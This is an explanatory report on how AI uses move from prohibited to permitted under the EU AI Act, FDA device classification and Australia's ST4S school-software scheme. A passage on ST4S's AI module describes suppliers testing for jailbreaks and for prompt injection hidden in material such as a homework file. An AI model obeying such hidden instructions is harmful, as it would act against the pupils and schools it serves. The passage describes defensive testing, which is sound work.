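# How safety frameworks move AI uses from prohibited to permitted

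## Why AI uses are excluded and what permission can mean

A safety framework is a set of rules by which a regulator, an assessment body or a company decides which uses of a technology to allow, and on what terms. Frameworks for artificial intelligence often include an exclusion list, a published list of uses that the framework's owner bans or will not assess. A use that is excluded one year may be open to testing the next and permitted the year after, and occasionally a use moves in the opposite direction. The requirements for removing a use from the list depend heavily on why the owner excluded it.

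Frameworks differ in how they treat software that infers pupils' emotions. A camera or microphone records a child in class, a model classifies the facial expression or tone of voice, and the teacher sees a label such as "bored" or "anxious". The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has banned such software in schools and workplaces since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a short guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S), an Australian programme that checks software for schools, does not assess emotion inference, according to its *ST4S Excluded / High Risk List*. A narrow version of the technology is legal even in European schools. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists assisting students with autism and improving accessibility for students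 who are blind or deaf among its examples of lawful use.

### From banned to unrestricted

A ban means nobody may use the software for that purpose, however good the product is. "Not assessable" is a weaker status, under which the framework's owner gives no verdict on any product, whether well made or dangerous. A use becomes assessable once the owner accepts it for testing, but that doesn't make it permitted, because the product may fail.

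Some permissions go to one applicant at a time. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) let a partner request an exception to certain restrictions. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards offered, and any approval covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. Local authorities can also decide case by case. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition shut out of New York State schools* reports that New York State bars its schools from buying or using facial recognition, but a school may adopt other biometric systems after officials have examined privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' opinions.

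Other permissions are open to anyone who meets stated conditions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs customers' use of its Claude models, lets a university use Claude to rank applicants if a qualified person with authority to change the ranking reviews it and the applicants are told of the AI's role. No one has to apply to Anthropic first. The least restricted uses have no special conditions, such as explaining how a medical treatment works in general rather than for a particular patient, but Anthropic's general prohibitions still apply to them.

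A single law can give the same software several of these statuses. The AI Act prohibits a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices to monitor them, but the ban doesn't cover customers' voices. A person may use an emotion-reading app to learn a language at home, but if a college requires its students to use that app, the European Commission considers the use prohibited. The Act classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, so it is regulated but not banned.

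### Schools, medical devices and AI companies

Most of the evidence on how uses move between these statuses comes from three settings. One is school technology assessment, where a body such as Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S) checks products for security, privacy and whether they work with other school systems, so that each school doesn't have to do it alone. ST4S has begun to pilot criteria for AI, but it cannot yet assess every AI use, and it encourages suppliers to check the exclusion list first.

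US medical device law is older and more exact. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes, and its *Regulatory Controls* lists the requirements for each. Class I devices, the lowest risk, must meet general controls, which include registering the manufacturer and reporting adverse events. Class II adds special controls, which are binding requirements, such as performance tests and labelling, written for one type of device. Class III adds premarket approval, a review in which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective before selling it. Most Class III devices sustain life, are implanted, or carry a potential for unreasonable risk. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most of them reached the market through 510(k) clearance,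 which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

A manufacturer can sell a class III device only with individual approval, which the FDA grants if the evidence is good enough. To ban a device altogether, the FDA uses a separate power, for which it must find that the device presents substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. The FDA (2016) applied this test in its rule against powdered medical gloves. Such bans are rare. The FDA's *Medical Device Bans* lists two in effect, on prosthetic hair fibres (1983) and on powdered gloves (2017), along with a 2024 proposal to ban electrical stimulation devices for self-injurious or aggressive behaviour. Moving a device type from class III to class II is therefore an imperfect parallel to permitting a prohibited AI use, because the manufacturer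 could already seek approval and now meets a shared standard instead of providing expensive individual proof. The parallel is still useful, because a small company that cannot pay for clinical trials may find class III as hard to get past as a prohibition, and because the FDA has to publish a summary of its evidence when it proposes to move an established device type.

AI companies write two kinds of rules that are easy to confuse. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a model. A frontier safety framework tells the developer which safeguards it must have in place for dangerous capabilities before it uses or releases a model. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of thresholds that map to required security and deployment measures. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes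 settings, and automated research. An emotion detector for classrooms would fall under the usage policy, because the frontier framework is concerned with what a model is able to do.

### Three grounds for exclusion

A framework's owner may exclude an AI use because nobody has produced the evidence to pass an existing test, because no adequate test exists, or because the owner considers the use wrong regardless of test results. Each reason implies a different way for the use to become permitted.

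Missing evidence is the most straightforward reason for excluding a use. The manufacturer of a class III medical device knows what evidence the FDA requires, runs the trials and submits the results. As the applicant, it does the work, pays for it and bears the risk of failure.

A missing test is a different problem, because the applicant can't solve it by improving the product. Someone, usually the framework's owner, has to write a test module, which is a set of criteria and tests that lets the framework judge a kind of use it could not judge before. One reason ST4S gives for not assessing certain products is that its framework does not yet have controls for their functions. US medical device law has a default with a similar effect. Types of device that were not on the market before 28 May 1976 go automatically into class III, "regardless of the risks they pose", according to the FDA's *Reclassification*.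 A harmless new device can therefore start in the same class as a heart valve, only because the FDA has not yet determined which controls would suffice for it.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, may be a current example of a use held back by the lack of a suitable test. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it, although in March the agency gave a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that such devices can perform differently in different environments and produce false content, and that some people want an entirely new framework for them. The lack of authorisations alone doesn't prove that a test is missing, since companies may have submitted few applications or weak ones.

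Other uses are excluded because the framework's owner considers them wrong in themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 44*, which gives the official reasons for the EU's ban on emotion inference, combines this kind of objection with a scientific one. The scientific objection is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person varies from occasion to occasion, so the systems are unreliable and generalise poorly. The other objection is that the systems are intrusive and that schools and employers hold power over the people whose feelings the software reads. A vendor could in principle answer the scientific objection with data, but better accuracy would not answer the second objection and could even strengthen it, because a system that correctly detects a fourteen-year-old's embarrassment every time intrudes on her more than one that guesses.

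The scope of the ban suggests that power matters more than accuracy. If unreliability were the deciding concern, the ban would probably also cover shops, yet a shop may lawfully use the same software, with the same error rate, on its customers, subject to regulation. The Commission's examples fit this reading. A school that trains actors may use emotion recognition in role-play as long as the results cannot affect anyone's evaluation or certification. The software is no more accurate in a drama class, but the school can't use the results against the student. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also identifies the imbalance of power as the main reason for the ban.

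Vendors can reply that errors do more damage where one side holds power over the other, so a system that made very few errors would remove part of the harm the recital describes. That seems right, but the system would be just as intrusive, and legislators would have to make a value judgement about whether intrusion alone justifies a ban. An exclusion of this kind ends when the people responsible for it change their minds, or when they accept that some variant of the use, such as a therapeutic one, does not involve the wrong they meant to prevent.

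In practice, the grounds for exclusion get mixed together. ST4S gives reasons for its list as a whole, not for each entry, and emotion inference appears on the list both as biometric processing and as student monitoring. A separate entry covers every use that the EU's AI Act prohibits. A new test module could establish how to measure a biometric product's accuracy and privacy, but it could not resolve the exclusion based on the EU ban. ST4S also warns suppliers that some uses may never come off the list. A supplier can't tell from the list whether to wait for a module, commission a study or give up.

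### Reclassification, exemption and redefinition

Regulators can also loosen restrictions on a use through reclassification, a formal decision that moves a whole type of use or product into a stricter or looser category. In 2020 the FDA moved medical image analyzers, software that helps clinicians read scans, from class III to a lower class, a change that could benefit every manufacturer of that type of product. In 2014 it moved sunlamps into a stricter class. If the FDA has already classified a device type, it needs new information about the device before it can change the class in either direction.

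An individual exemption permits one party's use while the category stays prohibited. Examples include OpenAI's partner exceptions and the contracts in which Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. A competitor that wants the same treatment has to ask separately, and may never learn why the company granted the first exemption. The medical exception to the EU's ban on emotion recognition differs because it is part of the rule, so anyone who meets its terms may rely on it. The Commission interprets those terms strictly. It reads "therapeutic" to mean certified medical devices, and considers software that screens pupils for depression or burnout still prohibited.

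Redefinition moves a use outside the rules by changing what a word covers, without anyone having judged the use safe. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, and some forms of advice to clinicians. The FDA has no authority over software that isn't a device. A product qualifies for the exclusion based on what its maker intends it to do, without any test of its performance, though Congress may well have been right that these products carry little risk.

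The emotion ban has similar limits. The Act does not count fatigue and pain as emotions, so a system that detects a tired driver is outside the ban. The ban covers inferring emotion from how a person types but not from what they write, because text is not biometric data. An exam system may use a camera to track a student's eyes and catch cheating, but not to detect anxiety. The Commission has tried to close one loophole by treating an "angry attitude" as an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum still finds emotion, mood and fatigue hard to separate, since all of them can show on the same face. Company rules are broader. OpenAI bans inferring emotions in education without mentioning biometric data, and Anthropic bans emotion recognition in any setting, both with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. A tool that detects distress in pupils' essays could therefore fall outside the European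 ban but still, on a plain reading, break the terms of the company whose model it uses.

### Two kinds of error

Someone deciding whether to permit an AI use can make two kinds of error. False permission is permitting a use that is unsafe, and false exclusion is excluding one that is safe enough. OpenAI acknowledges both when it promises to update its rules so that they are not "overly restrictive" or so that they protect users better. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA is trying to balance control of novel AI tools against access to low-risk products.

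Wrongly permitting an AI use and wrongly excluding one harm different people. If a school adopts an emotion detector that doesn't work, it harms the pupil who is wrongly labeled as disengaged, and she probably had no say in the purchase. If a regulator clears a poor diagnostic tool, patients suffer missed or mistaken diagnoses. The vendor and the regulator may later face lawsuits and damage to their reputations, but only if someone traces the harm back to the decision. False exclusion harms the people the product would have helped, such as an autistic student who goes without a tool for understanding classmates. They may never find out that such a tool was possible, while the vendor, which also loses, knows what it has lost and has good reason to complain.

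When assessors refuse to assess a use, they pass the decision to someone else, who can still permit a bad use or reject a good one. A school that is free to buy an unassessed product must judge it with less expertise than the assessors have, and a cautious school will turn down good products along with bad ones.

When a use is excluded because a test or evidence is missing, somebody could in principle find out whether it is "safe enough". That question applies much less well to objections of principle. If a parent doesn't want any camera reading her son's moods, a low error rate would not show that she was mistaken, because her objection doesn't depend on the software failing.

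## Who can reopen an exclusion

A company that sells classroom emotion detectors in Europe has nobody to apply to if it thinks the ban is a mistake, though it can lobby to change the law like anyone else. In the United States, a company with a new kind of medical software can ask the FDA to move the software out of the strictest device class, and the FDA has 120 days by law to decide.

### Bans and high-risk uses in the EU

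Article 5 of the AI Act lists the bans, including the one on inferring emotions. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which are legal but will have to meet requirements on matters such as testing, data quality and risk management. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify how the Act works. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to the emotion ban or to its exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

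Only new legislation can change Article 5, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would both have to agree. Annex III is easier to change because the Commission can add, modify or remove high-risk uses by delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act itself, and the act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

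Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it finds that the use belongs to one of the eight areas already listed there and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. In both cases it must weigh eleven criteria, including the harm already done, whether people can opt out, how much power the user of the system has over them, and the likely benefits.

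Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one, because a comparison with other listed uses can justify adding it, but being safer than they are isn't enough to remove it. The Commission's summary of the removal test is looser than the Act, since it requires only that the use no longer pose a "high risk of harm". A use with a moderate but significant risk would pass the Commission's version but fail the Act's, which is the one that applies.

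A single product can also be exempt from the high-risk rules while its category stays on the list. Under Article 6, a provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system, and it can't use this exemption if the system profiles people. The Commission may add new grounds for exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence that the systems they would cover pose no significant risk. It must delete an existing ground if the evidence indicates that this is necessary to maintain protection.

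None of these powers would allow emotion detectors in classrooms. Article 5 bans emotion recognition in schools, and Annex III separately lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. If the Commission deleted the Annex III entry, shops using the software would have fewer duties, but the ban in schools would remain. If legislators lifted the ban, the software would become high-risk in schools too. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

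The vendor's most realistic option is to qualify for the medical or safety exception. The Commission cannot repeal the ban, but it has some influence over the ban's scope. Its narrow reading of "therapeutic" comes from guidelines, which it could revise without asking Parliament, although the courts would have the final say.

### What the EU's first annual review produced

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether either list needs amending, and to report to Parliament and the Council. It delivered its first report in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Neither Article 7 nor Article 112 gives companies or citizens a right to petition for a change. The Commission consults them and then decides which changes to pursue.

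The Act has no criteria for reviewing the bans, so the Commission inferred some from the law's purpose. It looks for harmful AI practices that the bans don't cover, then checks whether other EU legislation already covers them. Both steps concern adding bans, so the method gives officials no way to conclude that an existing ban is too broad, however good the evidence.

The information that the Commission collected also favours adding bans over lifting them. The Commission analysed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The database uses AI to collect incidents from public sources, mostly media coverage, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It doesn't record pupils who would have benefited from a banned product, so it can show that a ban is missing but not that an existing ban is unnecessary.

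The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation. Just over 10% of respondents proposed further bans, and most did not ask to remove any. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied, so these results are weaker evidence of support for the existing list than they appear. Most of the member states that took part also saw no need for amendments, mainly because they had little experience with the bans. National enforcement did not begin until August 2026.

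Many respondents wanted the ban on emotion recognition extended, for example to migration. The Commission declined for the time being because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people. Those rules had not started to apply, so there could hardly be any such evidence. The Commission will keep monitoring the question, and its next assessment is due in 2026.

The review did identify one gap in Article 5, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities did not apply, because these systems don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

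The Omnibus closed the gap with two new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. A developer breaks them if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces the material without significant technical modification. A person or organisation using the system breaks them only by using it to produce such material. A general image generator can stay on the market if its safeguards are adequate, so whether an outright ban applies can depend partly on evidence about the product.

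The annual review probably contributed little to this. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a summary from the Portuguese government, dates the political agreement on the new bans to 7 May, about two weeks before the Commission delivered its report.

### Three routes out of class III

US medical device law automatically excludes new types of device from the easier routes to market by placing them in class III, whatever their risk, until the FDA acts. A company can avoid this if its device is substantially equivalent to an older one that doesn't need premarket approval. Otherwise, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides three ways to change the class, which the FDA describes as follows:

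| Section of the Act | Which devices | Who can start it | Expert panel | What the FDA publishes | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 513(e) | Types that the FDA has already classified | The FDA, or any interested person by petition | Must meet | A proposed order with a summary of the evidence, then a final order | For a lower class, that its controls are sufficient; for a move from class II to III, that general and special controls are not |
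| 513(f)(3) | Newer types that are in class III automatically | The FDA, or a manufacturer or importer by petition | Optional for petitions | An order which, if it approves a petition, gives the reasons and any health risks | That the controls of the new class provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| 513(f)(2), De Novo | A novel device with no equivalent on the market | The company that wants to sell it | Not required | A classification order, including any special controls | That general controls, alone or with special controls, provide the same assurance |

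The procedure under section 513(e) is the most public. The FDA acts on a petition or on its own initiative, based on new information about the device. It publishes its proposal and the scientific evidence for it, convenes the panel, and considers public comments before making the change final. In 2012 Congress replaced formal rulemaking with an administrative order but kept the panel and the comments.

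Under section 513(f)(3), a manufacturer can submit a petition if its product is in class III only because it is new. The FDA decides whether it wants a panel's advice, then approves or denies the petition.

When Congress created the De Novo pathway in 1997, a company had to file a 510(k) application claiming that its device was equivalent to an older one, have the FDA reject the claim, and then ask for a new classification. Since 2012, a company that finds no suitable older device to compare its own to can file a De Novo request directly.

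Caption Health used De Novo for software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. According to the Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), the company applied on 28 September 2022 and the FDA placed the device in class II on 24 February 2023, after 149 days rather than 120. The FDA concluded that it knew enough to write special controls for the whole device type. Developers must, for instance, test the software on data they did not use to train it, include enough patients from important subgroups, and describe on the label the situations in which it may fail.

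The order did not appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, until June 2026, more than three years after the classification took effect. The delay didn't affect Caption Health, which already had its decision, but anyone who relied on the journal would not have learned of the new device type until then.

### Patient-facing generative AI

Companies that want to offer generative AI to patients are now working out which route to take. On 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. On 25 June, however, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods.

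The clearance may have been six months old by then. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), a database record, the agency received the submission for a product called UpDoc on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. The software helps patients follow an insulin plan their clinician has set. The FDA's decision summary lists a "Conversation Service" among the software's components and names an existing product, the d-Nav System, as the predicate.

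d-Nav calculates insulin doses, and the FDA recorded UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator too. UpDoc therefore never had to ask whether a chatbot may take part in treating patients. It asked whether one insulin calculator was equivalent to another, and the FDA agreed that it was.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) plausibly explains why this worked. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA clearances, so it has an interest in making the route look usable. In its interpretation, the language model collects facts from the patient and passes them to fixed rules, which calculate the dose within limits the clinician set. The main danger is then that the model will record a glucose reading wrongly rather than invent a dose. The application included no clinical testing, although Innolitics traces the technology to a randomised trial at Stanford.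 Innolitics was unsure whether the June announcement and the December clearance concerned the same version of the product.

In September 2026 the US health department, which includes the FDA, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but still none with generative AI. This appears to contradict UpDoc's announcement. The most likely explanation seems to be that the department doesn't count a device whose dosing decisions come from fixed rules, but that is a guess. Neither account includes an authorised device in which a generative model itself decides on treatment, so the disagreement matters less than it first appears.

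Patients can still use some generative AI that the FDA has not authorised. The TEMPO pilot programme exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Innolitics reports that the product is already on the US market and that the data will support a later 510(k) or De Novo application. Patients therefore use the product before the company completes its evidence, which reverses the usual order. The FDA itself has warned that mental health chatbots may work with or without a clinician's oversight and introduce novel risks.

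On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that outlines a "competency assessment" for devices, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. A device would first go through benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

The ideas in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not yet policy. FDA stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal authority. If they do, part of the decision would be up to Congress.

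Many companies are focusing on administrative tools that fall outside device regulation until the FDA clarifies its requirements, according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she says. An agency's power to reopen a question is less useful to a company that can't tell what evidence would settle it.

### Legislative locks and agency decisions

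The European arrangement protects a ban from pressure. A vendor that wants the emotion ban lifted has to persuade the Commission, Parliament and national governments, much of it in public. The Omnibus left the ban unchanged, even though it gave companies another sixteen months before the high-risk rules apply.

The drawback is that mistaken exclusions may last a long time. Suppose a careful study found that a banned classroom tool reliably detected distress, and that pupils and parents wanted it. No official would have to respond, and the annual review, as the Commission conducts it, would not cover the question.

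But legislation can be fast. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and the final regulation dates from 8 July 2026, so the new bans on sexual deepfakes passed in less than eight months. They were part of a bill already in progress, and they addressed a harm with visible victims. The people who lose from a false exclusion are unlikely to create the same urgency. One fast amendment is weak evidence, but it suggests that requiring legislation to change the bans slows lifting them more than adding them. This requirement also keeps the bans stable only while legislators leave the Act alone, because a bill that opens the Act for one purpose gives everyone a chance to seek changes to the rest.

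An agency can correct a false exclusion much faster than Congress can. A company with good evidence can demand a decision, and the FDA can make one without a vote in Congress. But everyone who wants a particular answer can also concentrate their pressure on the FDA. Its discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients and healthcare providers as well as device companies.

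The business lobby had other opportunities to be heard. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access, discourage investment and cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI. It also mentions a roundtable it held in July with more than fifty leaders, including FDA representatives. This is not improper, and the Chamber does say that the framework could be wrong "in either direction". But patients who might be harmed by a faulty chatbot are unlikely to be able to arrange a similar meeting with the FDA.

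Public procedure is the main safeguard against one-sided pressure, but US law requires the most of it for the devices that regulators know best. Reclassifying an established device type under section 513(e) requires a panel, a published proposal and a comment period. A novel device can go through De Novo without any of these, and UpDoc needed only a 510(k). The FDA could reply that its staff examine the data in every case, and that a panel for each new product would bring back the delays that Congress tried to remove. The FDA can also move a device type into a stricter class later, though it has to show that the existing controls are insufficient.

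The choice between the two designs depends partly on why a use was excluded. An agency is well placed to judge new evidence about accuracy or safety, but whether schools should read children's emotions at all is more naturally a question for elected legislators. The EU's emotion ban rests on both kinds of objection. Because the ban is in Article 5, legislators would have to act to reopen it even if only the science had changed.

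## Writing tests for AI uses in schools that could not be assessed

ST4S can start assessing a new kind of product by writing criteria for it, without waiting for a parliament to act, but it cannot make a product legal or illegal in Australia or New Zealand. Education Services Australia, a not-for-profit company that answers to education ministers, coordinates the scheme. A working group sets the criteria, with members from government agencies in both countries and from Catholic and independent schools.

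A decision by ST4S not to assess a product still matters to its supplier, who then has no report to show schools. The Victorian Department of Education's *ICT software schools risk assessment* requires schools in the state to check for an ST4S report before they buy software or renew a licence, and to carry out any actions in the report that apply to them.

### The exclusion list in April 2025

Many entries on the list have nothing to do with AI. ST4S does not assess firewalls, password managers or smoke alarms, presumably because a scheme for checking classroom software has little to contribute on them. The AI entries mostly concern sensitive information and decisions about pupils. These are the main ones that Safer Technologies 4 Schools published in April 2025:

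| Type of AI use | What ST4S will not assess | What it will assess, or may |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics and personal attributes | Face recognition, eye tracking, voice cloning, predicting emotions, disability or learning difficulties | Biometrics used only for logging in on a device or for accessibility, if ST4S agrees after a review |
| Student monitoring | Tracking web browsing, behaviour, emotions or concentration | No exception listed |
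| Administrative decisions | Vetting enrolment or scholarship applications, handling complaints, discipline | No exception listed |
| Health and wellbeing | Processing health data, or giving what a young person could reasonably take for health advice | No exception listed |
| Profiling | Profiles that help to develop the model or serve purposes outside the school's main interest | Profiles used only to adapt a student's learning |
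| Chatbots for students | General chatbots that nobody designed for schools, or that schools cannot restrict | Chatbots designed for students or education |
| Personal information | Products designed to process it, such as those that ask for a student's name or gender | Products that remove identifying details before the model receives the information |

Some of these exclusions look much easier to lift than others. ST4S also declines to assess AI tools that connect to a school's file store, such as Microsoft SharePoint, and read its documents. Controlling which files a program can open is a familiar security problem, so a new module could probably address it. Software that vets scholarship applications raises harder questions about fairness and appeals. The ST4S entry on administrative decisions makes no exception for human review, unlike Anthropic's rule on ranking university applicants.

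The list also has a catch-all that lets ST4S refuse any AI that its staff, a member of the working group or "a reasonable member of the school community" might consider invasive, unethical or against students' interests. A supplier can't run a test for that. Even after ST4S has written criteria for a type of product, it could refuse a particular product because a reasonable person objects to it.

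### From pilot to module

The work began in October 2023, when Australia's education ministers approved a national framework for generative AI in schools and gave Education Services Australia $1 million to set expectations for products. The organisation planned to add privacy and security standards for AI to ST4S. It also planned separate human rights and wellbeing standards for checking developers' claims that a product explains its results, does not discriminate and lets people contest its decisions. It would work with the Australian Education Research Organisation to draft a method for testing whether AI products help students learn.

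ST4S then wrote a module on cybersecurity, privacy and safety. It first invited companies to the pilot that had dealt with the scheme before and had recently added AI to their products. It later admitted some newcomers and some services that the working group requested, and gave suppliers extra time to fix whatever fell short. The module entered the framework in June 2024 as the only change in version 2023.2, according to ST4S (2024).

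A pilot of this kind can show whether suppliers understand the criteria and can meet them. This one probably revealed little about the uses on the exclusion list, because the module excluded them from the start. ST4S would have learned how to assess a lesson planner or a tutoring chatbot, but not software that measures concentration.

Version 2024.1 followed in January 2025 with about ten changes. In most of them, ST4S asked suppliers for more information about how they integrate AI services and about the terms of service that govern the models. ST4S (2025) lists the same examples of uses it will not assess as it did for the previous version: biometrics, sensitive or personal information, student monitoring and administrative decisions. ST4S had said that advice from government and industry could change some exclusions, but its summaries of the two versions show none of these uses becoming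 assessable. The summaries may omit smaller edits to individual entries. The large change was the first one, when ST4S began accepting AI features made for education.

ST4S has since added version 2025.1 and a Responsible AI Standard with its own supplier guide. The April 2025 list is therefore dated, and ST4S warned at the time that the list would change as the team evaluated new uses.

Lifting several of the exclusions seems to depend on the parts of the 2023 plan that lie outside security and privacy. Suppose a school wants software to sort scholarship applications. A student who loses out needs to know that the software doesn't mark down applicants from poorer suburbs, and needs a way to challenge the result. Criteria for non-discrimination and contestability would address this, but a test of whether outsiders can hack the model would not.

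Suppliers, researchers and advocacy groups may propose new criteria or whole modules to ST4S. Education Services Australia considers the proposals first and may take them to the working group. Only Education Services Australia or a member of the working group can submit draft criteria for endorsement. Schools can comment on the criteria only through their education department. Parents and pupils do not appear among the groups that ST4S invites to comment, although an advocacy group could speak for them. A company that wants its type of product assessed therefore has a more direct way to propose changes than the people who would use the product.

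### What a supplier has to show

The module requires security, privacy and safety tests. For security, the supplier must try to jailbreak its own product by phrasing requests so that the model breaks its rules. It must also test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a homework file. The privacy tests check that personal information does not reach the model, and the safety tests check for inappropriate content in the product's output.

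The supplier must also appoint an AI ethics lead who is independent of the development team. The lead handles complaints, oversees new features and makes sure the testing happens. This independence is limited because the lead still works for the company that wants to pass the tests. The supplier must also keep users' data out of AI training unless the user opts in, and make it clear to young people that they are dealing with an AI.

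For an ST4S assessment, the supplier completes a questionnaire and attests that its answers are true, and some answers require supporting documents. The ST4S team then analyses and validates the responses. Its published outline of the process includes no step in which assessors attack the chatbot themselves, although validation may include some hands-on checking. ST4S's *Vendor Guide* sets out the minimum acceptable answers and marks the critical criteria, so suppliers know in advance what answers the assessors are looking for.

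Evidence from Britain raises some concern about assessments that rely on paperwork. The EDDS Institute told a parliamentary committee that the education platforms it audited typically used documents and policy statements to show compliance, rather than controls that an auditor could verify. Several platforms that processed children's data could not produce evidence of basics such as cybersecurity testing. These were not ST4S assessments, and a scheme that queries the documents it requests should catch some of these gaps. But a supplier's report that it tested for jailbreaks is much weaker evidence than a transcript of the attempts, and testing by someone other than the supplier is stronger still.

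Products that ST4S rates "Low risk", "Medium risk" or "Use Responsibly" can all qualify for its badge, so passing does not mean that ST4S considers a product low-risk. A school that sees the badge knows that the product met a minimum standard and that there is a report to read.

An assessment lasts two years, or less if the product changes significantly, according to ST4S's *How long is an assessment valid for?*. The supplier is responsible for reporting such changes, and badge holders repeat a shorter self-check every year. Two years is a long time for a product built on a language model, particularly if another company runs the model. An update to that model can change how a chatbot answers a fourteen-year-old even if the supplier has not changed its own code, and the supplier is the first to decide whether the change is significant enough to report.

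### How exceptions narrow an exclusion

ST4S can accept some products without removing an entry from the list. For example, it accepts chatbots designed with students or education in mind. This gives suppliers a practical step to take, such as adding controls that let a school restrict who uses the chatbot and how.

However, a product's design is weak evidence of how pupils will treat it. GovTech reports a warning from the EDSAFE AI Alliance, a nonprofit, that young people struggle to distinguish AI as a teaching tool from AI as a social companion. The alliance also finds that the boundary between general-purpose technology and software built for schools is eroding. A homework tutor and a consumer chatbot may run on the same model, and a lonely pupil can confide in either. The exception only allows the tutor to be assessed, so it does little harm if the tests that follow cover pupils confiding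 in the tutor as well as using it for homework.

The exception for adaptive learning depends on what the student's profile is used for. Software may build a profile of a student to recommend what she should study next, as long as the profile is used only for that purpose and benefits the student or the school. If the supplier also used the record of her mistakes to improve its model, the product would return to the excluded list. An assessor can't tell how the profile will be used by inspecting the software, so the exception relies on contracts, data controls and the supplier's assurances.

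Adaptive learning is also close to another use that ST4S will not assess, predicting learning difficulties. A reading program that detects that a boy keeps confusing "b" and "d" and gives him more practice is adapting his learning, but if it reports to his teacher that he probably has dyslexia, it is predicting a learning difficulty. The program may have analysed the same data in both cases. The distinction is defensible because a label, unlike an extra exercise, can follow a child for years, but it also excludes screening tools that could get help to a child earlier.

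ST4S is more cautious about accessibility. Voice recognition and live transcription tools process voices, which are biometric data, but deaf students may depend on them. Suppliers must contact the ST4S team before requesting an assessment and "may have an exemption subject to review". Case-by-case review suits unusual products, but it gives later suppliers no rule to follow.

### England's added requirements

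England's Department for Education (DfE) tells suppliers how an AI product should behave, whereas ST4S starts from a list of uses that it won't consider. The DfE's *Generative AI product safety standards* cover tools for planning lessons, adapting content, marking work and helping with research and writing, as well as chatbots that act as tutors. The first version, *Generative AI product safety expectations*, required products to alert staff if a pupil seemed to disclose a safeguarding problem, such as abuse. Products also had to report attempts to reach prohibited content, in terms that non-experts could understand.

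The Department for Education published that version in January 2025 and added standards on 19 January 2026, according to its *Generative AI* (2025). The new standards cover pupils' cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. According to Chantler-Hicks's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*, the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, said the aim was to "get ahead of emerging harms". She referred to high-profile cases that suggested a possible link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

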